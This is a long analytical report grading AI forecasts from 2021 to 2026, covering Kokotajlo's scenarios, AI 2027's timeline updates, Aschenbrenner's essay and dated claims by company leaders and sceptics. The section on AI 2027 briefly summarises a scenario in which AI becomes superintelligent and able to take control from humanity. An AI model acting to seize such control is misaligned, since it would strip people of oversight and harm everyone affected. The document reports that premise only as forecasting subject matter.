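In early 2025 a reader of the essay picked out 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024 and marked each one.

| Mark | Claims for 2022 | Claims for 2023 | Claims for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
| All marks | 9 | 10 | 16 | **35** |

The totals here are the sums of the yearly figures. The grader's own totals include only 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which omits two claims. This error hardly matters, but the marks are rough in other ways. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition and searched the web only when particularly unsure. The grader also changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo, so the exercise was not fully independent. Lifland did not check every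 mark or endorse them all.

Kokotajlo's success rate is 54% if ambiguous claims count as misses, 73% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. Even the lowest figure is good for a story he never meant anyone to grade line by line. Some of the claims were easy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022. Others were harder, such as his prediction that in 2023 AI companies would earn back the cost of training a model within about a year, which few people expected in 2021.

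The grader used the scale that Arb Research had applied to the science-fiction writers, on which 2 is unambiguously right and 0 is unambiguously wrong. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 by the grader's figures, or 1.34 by the table above, and Asimov averaged 0.82. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo was predicting little more than three years ahead at most. The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. One would expect such a decline when each year's predictions rest on guesses about the year before, although the yearly samples are small.

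### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong

The interview with Collier took place in early 2026, so it also covers the last two years of the story.

| Year in the story | Kokotajlo's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over computer chips | Right, but the fight began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; most of the factories were late and the shortage grew worse |
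| 2024 to 2026 | AI propaganda spreads, and political groups retreat to separate internets | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Progress comes from letting models work longer before they answer | Right |
| 2025 | Agents use computers and the web on their own, after training on games | Right about the agents, wrong about the training |
| 2026 | AI assistants come into wide use | Right |

Kokotajlo's best prediction is probably about longer reasoning. He wrote that in 2025 bigger models would no longer be exciting, and that researchers would be "making them run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". The prediction was specific enough that it could have turned out wrong, and it describes the reasoning models and agents of 2025 well.

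Kokotajlo correctly predicted that companies would build AI agents, but he was wrong about how they would train them. He expected companies to combine language models with the game-playing AI of the 2010s and train the agents on the board game Diplomacy. Companies instead used mathematics, programming and web research. He also wrongly expected assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he should have done some rough sums, because processing a game's images is very expensive and would bring in little extra money.

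His worst miss was about politics. In the story, governments and parties use AI to persuade and censor people, until by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use entirely different software. Kokotajlo had seen technology companies moderating political speech in 2021 and assumed that they would do more of it, with AI, until their opponents built their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies became more neutral or changed sides. Kokotajlo conceded that he was "probably just wrong", but thought bots might be influencing opinion as much as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Nobody can check that claim, but separate internets would have been easy to see, and they did not appear.

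Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world, as Kokotajlo had with chip factories. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had not predicted humanoid robots or self-driving cars for these years and had been too cautious about adoption. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and more than a billion do. One wrong guess about factories isn't enough to show a general bias, though the grader of the 2022 to 2024 claims had the impression that Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about society. The same was true of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

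The two reviewers disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The grader listed it among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because some companies did train bigger models, and Kokotajlo accepted her correction. Whether he was right depends on how much bigger a model must be to count as "substantially" bigger.

Collier asked how much this record should move her towards believing his later work. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. Readers have returned to this essay partly because it did so well, and nobody has gathered the other scenarios from 2021 for comparison, so its record is subject to a selection effect. That effect is less of a concern than it would be for a single correct prediction, because 19 claims in one essay are harder to get right by chance.

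### The pace of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group Kokotajlo founded, published a second scenario, "AI 2027", which they wrote in the same way. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company and then AI research. During 2027 it improves so quickly that it becomes far better than people at every kind of mental work (superintelligent) and able to take control from humanity.

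In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. At a pace of 50%, something that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality. In February 2026 they estimated that the measurable parts were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions for 2025 were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the first estimate to about 75%.

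The single figure combines results that varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The result for programming depends on which prediction the authors compare it with. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model. But the graph published with AI 2027 contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that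 curve. Readers in April 2025 saw the steeper curve, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of what AI 2027 told the public, while 1.04 is a better guide to whether the underlying reasoning was sound.

In the story, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their own version of the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

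The authors graded their own work, and Kurzweil's 86% shows how badly self-grading can go. They did it better than he did, publishing every measurable prediction in a spreadsheet and choosing an average across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, over an average across individual predictions, which would have given 75%. But they still chose what to measure and supplied some of the numbers. One measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, fell behind schedule mainly because they lowered their own estimate of its early-2025 level. An outsider repeating the exercise might get a noticeably different figure.

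The pace also mostly measures the ordinary part of the scenario, in which models improve and companies grow. The dramatic part depends on AI speeding up its own development, which a measurement from 2025 can't test.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The year in the title of AI 2027 was never its authors' average expectation for AGI. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028, meaning he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. By late 2025 he was saying around 2030, but after that his estimates began to move earlier.

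In 2026 the group published regular forecasts for a more limited milestone, the "Automated Coder". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecaster | Median in January 2026 | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

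Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the spring change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had revised its measurements, new models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months, so a substantial part of his change came from his impression of one model.

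By August the group had a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He put the Automated Coder at twenty times as fast, a gain of 19, and thought the gain doubled every five months. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also used other evidence.

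The medians look more precise than they are. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The August update also put progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, up again from July.

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in AI 2027. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't use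 both. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The group had badly missed a three-month forecast. In August, even the fastest version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. The group had underestimated the speed-up, which counts against the suspicion that it always exaggerates. But after its model failed so quickly, the group should not be very sure of the dates it drew up in the following days. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom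 of that range AI's share is only about 1.2.

Kokotajlo's changing dates are still more informative than Kurzweil's date for longer lives, which has only moved later. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish probabilities, explain what changed their minds, and have moved their dates both earlier and later. A listener can learn more from these changes than from the exact year, which the next update may move by another twelve months.

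### Karthik Tadepalli's objection

Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger who had at first largely confirmed METR's findings, soon decided that people were reading too much into them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only that AI can automate AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts in every field may require data that is slow to collect, which METR's report doesn't address.

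Suppose someone sees a 75% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and, if so, a 60% chance that AI better than experts at everything follows by the end of that year. The chance of both is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, near the middle of the group's range. Someone who agrees on the first estimate but puts the second at 10% gets 7.5%. METR's report could persuade both people to raise their first estimate, but it gives neither a reason to change the second, which is the one they disagree on.

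Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out computing power for training new models as a major cause, but not computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive. By one model he uses, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. He expects computing power for experiments to matter about as much as AI does.

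His remaining argument concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier assumed a factor of 7, but he calculated that a company with that much help should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, which he finds implausible. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest models, which by his calculation implies a factor of only about 1.3. That figure is probably too low for the total effect of AI, because the researchers were comparing the newest models with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. The true factor could be almost anywhere between 1.3 and 7, so the cause of the acceleration remains unclear, but his point about the second step holds whatever the cause is.

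### Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. According to Fortune (2026), he now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's principles. That suggests he believes what he wrote, although his investments will do better if others come to believe it.

Aschenbrenner's essay, *Situational Awareness*, relies less on narrative than Kokotajlo's stories and more on arithmetic. It argued that the computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, and that better algorithms were adding as much again, for a combined factor of ten a year. Teaching models to use tools and reason at length brought further gains. *Situational Awareness* extended these trends and concluded that AGI by 2027, meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher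 or engineer, was "strikingly plausible". The phrase has the same weakness as Hassabis's "few short years", since something can be strikingly plausible and still not happen.

A reader who checked Aschenbrenner's figures after one year found most of them on track. Investment, chip production and electricity use were close to his projections. Revenue and the largest groups of chips that companies used for a single training run were behind them.

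Two evaluations of Aschenbrenner's predictions appeared about two years after he made them. The AI model Claude wrote most of the first, from March 2026, which lists revenue as his clearest miss. The keeper of an online scorecard published the second in June 2026, also with substantial help from Claude. It rates three predictions as on track (model capabilities, growth in computing power and the surge in investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as not yet due. The prediction rated wrong was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026, Chinese open models were only three to six months behind.

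A reader replied that the best models were still proprietary, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. The scorecard's keeper partly accepted this but did not change the mark. Under a rule the keeper had already published, the claim will count as unresolved again if the gap grows beyond about eighteen months for two generations of models. Few people who score AI predictions have set such a rule.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast shows how much a verdict can depend on the grading date and the exact wording. He extended a trend of OpenAI's revenue doubling every six months, which implied that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. When Claude graded the claim in March, the most generous figure it could find was $60 billion. A commenter objected that the deadline was still months away and that being wrong by less than a factor of two "doesn't seem that bad".

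AI companies' revenue then grew very fast. According to You and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI was earning over $40 billion a year by August, and Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic then reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Whose AI revenue has to reach $100 billion a year | Annual rate | When | Verdict |
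|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | $37 billion | April 2026 | Far short |
| Anthropic's | $65 billion | End of July 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic's | $81 billion | End of October 2026 | Still short |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's together | $105 billion | August 2026 | Reached, slightly late |
| The whole generative AI industry's | About $175 billion | June 2026 | Reached in time |

Aschenbrenner's forecast was about a single company, so on a strict reading it was wrong. If Anthropic keeps growing as it did between July and October, it will reach $100 billion in about January 2027, some seven months late. Even that date depends on accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy its models through another company's cloud service, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that annual revenue from Azure, its cloud business, had passed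 $100 billion, but much of that has nothing to do with AI, so it would be a mistake to count Azure as meeting the forecast on time.

A forecast that was seven months late would still have been very useful to someone making plans in 2024. The March verdict was correct by the forecast's wording, but it made him look further off than he turned out to be.

The claims that mattered most to Aschenbrenner's argument are harder to judge. He wanted the American government to treat AI as a matter of national security because he foresaw a race with China and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The March evaluation at first covered the race only briefly, and added a section on it after a commenter, who saw no sign of such a race, called it the crux of the essay. Others replied that Chinese companies had become more competitive and that successful spying might not be public yet. His deadlines for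 the project and for AGI haven't passed yet. His views on investment and computing power therefore deserve some weight, but his record doesn't yet support or undermine what he wrote about governments.

### Why a long story is almost never entirely true

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Each detail an author adds to a scenario therefore lowers its overall probability or leaves it unchanged. If a scenario contains twenty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

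The same scenario should still get about sixteen of its claims right (20 × 0.8), and it has a 91% chance of getting at least fourteen. So it is a mistake to dismiss a scenario because some of its details failed, or to believe all of it because most of its early details came true.

The claims in a real story are rarely independent. In the worst case, each event can happen only if the one before it has happened. If each of twenty events then has an 80% chance of following the last, the chance that the whole story is correct is still 1%, but the expected number of correct claims is about four, compared with sixteen if the claims were independent. The events in Kokotajlo's first essay evidently depended less on each other. Agents arrived although nobody trained them on Diplomacy, and chip controls came two years earlier than in the story.

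The later events in AI 2027 depend on one another more than the earlier ones do. AI has to automate programming before it can automate research, and in the story it has to automate research before it becomes superintelligent. If an early step fails or takes ten years, most of the later predictions fail too. Accurate predictions for the first year should therefore raise confidence in the ending much less than in the second year.

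### Why detail is persuasive

But people tend to find stories more believable as the details accumulate. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second event can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the first. But the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

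Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll described asking people, just before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the election.

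Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments of this kind in 1991. He concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily treat it as true, and while doing so they notice evidence that fits and interpret doubtful evidence in its favor. The effect weakened when they also had to explain how things might turn out differently.

None of this research was about AI, and the estimates in Istanbul were all tiny, so we can't use it to judge how far AI 2027 has misled anyone. It does suggest that readers should distrust the feeling, after reading a vivid scenario, that they can see how it would happen. A scenario's author may need this warning more than readers do, having spent months imagining the events.

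### Kokotajlo's defence of the form

Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and that he wants people to make ordinary forecasts as well. He gives several reasons for writing stories anyway.

Kokotajlo argues that scenarios stop people from talking past each other. Two researchers can argue about a "fast" or "slow" transition to advanced AI without noticing that they mean different things by the word. If each writes down what happens in each year, they can see where they disagree. His group's own work supports him, because nobody could have measured the pace of a vision without dated figures.

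Writing a story can also raise neglected questions that are worth asking early, even if the author's answers are only half right. When Kokotajlo reached 2026 in his first essay, he had to decide what chatbots would say about their own feelings, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2021. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that customers would then push companies towards more interesting answers. He considers this partly right. Companies did begin that way, and several have since given their models more distinctive characters, but Collier pointed out that some of these companies seem to have acted from conviction and not in response to customers.

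He also argues that writing out every step shows whether a future is plausible. An idea that sounded crazy may turn out to need only reasonable steps, and one that sounded sensible may have plot holes that the author can't fix. Finding such a hole teaches the author something. The argument is weaker when a crazy-sounding idea comes to seem reasonable, because Koehler's review suggests that imagining a future makes it seem more plausible even if it is no more likely.

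The remedy in those experiments was to explain the alternative as well. AI 2027 has two endings, one much better for humanity than the other, but they split only in late 2027, when AI has already taken over AI research. To judge the date, a reader needs an equally careful third story in which AI is still improving in 2035 and people still do most of the research.

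## Company leaders and prominent sceptics, 2018 to 2026

Neither Kokotajlo nor Aschenbrenner was running an AI company when he made his predictions. Company leaders see new models before the public does, and they benefit when the public expects rapid progress. Their best-known critics have built reputations on expecting less. Both groups have made claims with dates, and the same marking rules apply to both. Each claim is judged as worded, against the latest deadline the wording allows. As under Luu's rules, a claim that something "may" happen gets no mark. Claims about what AI can do are marked separately from claims about its effects on companies and jobs.

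### Dario Amodei on computer code

Amodei made his best-known forecast, about programming, on 10 March 2025, in a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Speaking of a world where AI writes 90% of code, he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first claim had a deadline of 10 September 2025. This report does not score the second, which he hedged with "may".

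He didn't say whose code he meant, but the most generous reading is Anthropic's own. About seven months after the talk, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI was writing around half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared software, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Anthropic later reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from single digits in February 2025.

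AI was therefore writing perhaps 10% of Anthropic's code when Amodei spoke in March 2025. Seven months later the share was about 50%, so his forecast of 90% was about as far off as a forecast of no change would have been. After fourteen months his forecast was much closer, and a forecast of little change would have been badly wrong.

The forecast does worse for programmers in general. In January, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at 20% to 40% in most other businesses. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, whose result Cross (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure for April with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents thought AI had generated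 or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. All these figures are below 90%, though EconoTimes points out that nobody can average such figures into a share for the whole industry, because they cover different people and use different definitions.

The percentage also depends on what people would have written without AI. John Gruber writes in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that he saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. By March 2026 he thought AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code, but that Amodei had made this sound too simple, because much of the code belongs to programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write 100 lines by hand, as before, and AI adds 900 lines of such programs, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of their work.

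For the same reason, Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. In an experiment cited by EconoTimes, METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks and found that they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. METR's follow-up in February 2026 found tentative signs that newer tools speed people up. Amodei said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. So his forecast about code did not imply that programmers would soon lose their jobs, though he expected AI to take over those remaining tasks eventually.

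Amodei judged his forecast more favourably than others did. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that listeners shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts at his own company. It also suggested reading "three to six months" as a chance of about 65% that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. That gives him a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.04 a sceptic would have scored by saying 20%.

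### Other leaders' dated claims

Jessica Taylor collects and marks AI predictions every year, and most of the wording in this table comes from her *2025 in AI predictions*.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI is "smarter than any one human", "probably" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | No mark |
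| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence arrives this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not yet true, with less than a month left |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians emerge, "likely" | July 2026 | About two months late on the clearest evidence |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI makes "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones later | 2028 and beyond | Too slow; significant results in mathematics came in 2026 |

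Altman, who runs OpenAI, was the most cautious of these speakers, at least about agents. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) used "may" when writing about agents, but in the sentence before he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Readers could easily have carried that confidence over to the agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, lists the agents as a miss, which would be fair if Altman had written "will". Coding agents have since spread quickly, and Cross reports that 90% of developers now use them every week, but few companies outside the software industry could have pointed to a material change in their output by the end of 2025.

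Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, has the worst record here. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, compares the April 2024 forecast with one from 31 August 2026, when Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus says Musk had simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. The later claim leaves out physical work and requires superhuman ability at everything else. But in the 28 months between the forecasts, Musk's date moved 24 months later, so it was almost as far away at the end as at the beginning, and a listener can learn very little from such a date. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each forecast and got no reply.

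Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did much better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls him one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In September 2026, fourteen months after Schmidt spoke, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Schmidt arguably met his deadline if some earlier result counts as "world-class".

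Schmidt's forecast is impressive because few specialists agreed with him. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. But Schmidt wasn't the only person making bold claims about mathematics. Taylor also lists Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. McLau, whom fewer people remember, was at least nine months too early.

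OpenAI's leaders forecast significant discoveries for 2028 and beyond when the company was about a year away from making them. Their forecast was too slow, which suggests that they do not always exaggerate.

### Leaders' dates for AGI

In the talk about code, Amodei also gave a probability, which company leaders rarely do. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two, three or maybe four years AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and would do any work that people do remotely. The four-year deadline is March 2029. If he meant 75%, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

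That same month, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", described in much the same way, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI date from any AI company and gives reasons for doubting it. Anthropic's date falls at the start of Amodei's range, and the official statement omits the 20% to 30% doubt he expressed. AI has arguably reached the standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines, including biology and engineering, and only a few months remain.

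Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, has for about fifteen years given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. This was at first far earlier than most of his colleagues expected, and the median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 was still 2040. On 25 November 2026, according to the news site Digg, he gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, would arrive before 2028. His older estimate will get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, because any 50% forecast does, so the score will be of little use in judging it. But if AGI arrives by 2028, Legg will have been much closer than the many experts who gave it only a small chance.

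Taylor quotes Hassabis as saying in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. His test was whether AI could invent a theory like relativity from the information Einstein had. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he now expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". The first forecast implies 2028 to 2030 and the second implies late 2028 to late 2029, so his dates have hardly moved, unlike Musk's. His forecast can therefore be checked soon, though its stability doesn't show that it is right.

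### The sceptics' claims

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, posted a long list of predictions with dates attached on his website on 1 January 2018. He has graded them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award with Hinton for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years.

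| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | AI researchers agree on the next big thing after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right by his own marking |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Holds until 2048 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | None | Wrong by 2023 |
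| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible still builds AI systems around today's kind of language model | January 2030 | Open |
| Marcus, 2025 | No single system does more than four of his ten tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | World-class AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | July 2026 | Right by two months at most |

Brooks's predictions can be assessed because he fixed his list in advance, gave years, and publishes his marks, good or bad. But many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These resemble Caplan's safe bets, because they stay right as long as nothing happens. They are worth more when well-known people are predicting the opposite, as they are with robots. When Marcus asked about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, Brooks called it a "hallucination". He said that no humanoid robot in actual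 use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person, or improving quickly. Brooks has spent decades getting robots to work in homes and factories, so he knows the work as radiologists knew theirs. He also co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt robots with legs.

Brooks's prediction about the next big thing after deep learning is harder to judge. He gave himself credit for it when language models like ChatGPT took over the field in 2023. But these models are a kind of deep learning, so a strict grader could say that nothing has come after it yet.

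LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a far larger model would never learn facts like the one about the table from text, because nobody writes them down. His claim had no deadline, and by the rule for metastatements a single counterexample was enough to refute it. About a year later, chatbots were answering questions of this kind correctly. His broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level AI, has not been settled, and AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending his estimate that such AI is about a decade away. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now gains if people think language models are a dead end.

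Marcus's ten tasks come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

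Taylor thought that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI could do "still looks to be approximately zero". That count is hard to defend, since a judge could reasonably treat OpenAI's Millennium Prize result from the same month as equal to a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus is scoring a bet he is a party to, and his count deserves as little trust as Amodei's "absolutely true". He may well win anyway, because Brundage needs AI to do eight of the tasks, and several require work good enough to win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

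If the first world-class result came in September 2026, then under the strict rules Schmidt missed his deadline and Marcus was technically correct. But "pure fantasy" means something with almost no chance of happening, and this happened about two months late. A mathematician planning for 2027 would have been far better off listening to Schmidt.

Other sceptics chose their words more carefully. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance". He was describing tasks for which "there is no good information on what the desired outcome is". Mathematicians can check a proof, so AI's results in mathematics refute his conclusion only as repeated by people who left out that condition. Some readers also left out the condition when they repeated Amodei's "cannot possibly".

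Sceptics' models can fail in the same way as optimists' models. Theodore Modis spent years arguing that Kurzweil's exponential curves were really S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of people. The figure for the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison of the groups

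Todd compared several groups' expectations with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public underestimated AI progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have proven records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on world affairs. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group to be mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take six to eighteen months.

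He has a small stake in this conclusion, because critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports his own wrong forecasts, most of which predicted progress that was too slow. "Almost everyone" may also be too strong, because Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median answers about that year's benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results.

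The rule works fairly well on the claims above, with one large exception. What Schmidt predicted within twelve months took fourteen. Amodei's six months became at least fourteen if he meant Anthropic, where AI's share of code was over 80% but perhaps not yet 90%. If he meant everyone's code, eighteen months ended in September 2026, and JetBrains' figure from that summer was only about half of what he predicted. According to EconoTimes, Sonar's respondents expect an average of 65% even in 2027. Amodei's prediction was nearly right for Anthropic, where he could decide how people worked, but much too early for other companies.

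Musk's forecast shows how generous the rule is. He made it in April 2024, with a deadline 20 months away. The rule allows three times that long, or 60 months, so the forecast won't count as wrong until April 2029.

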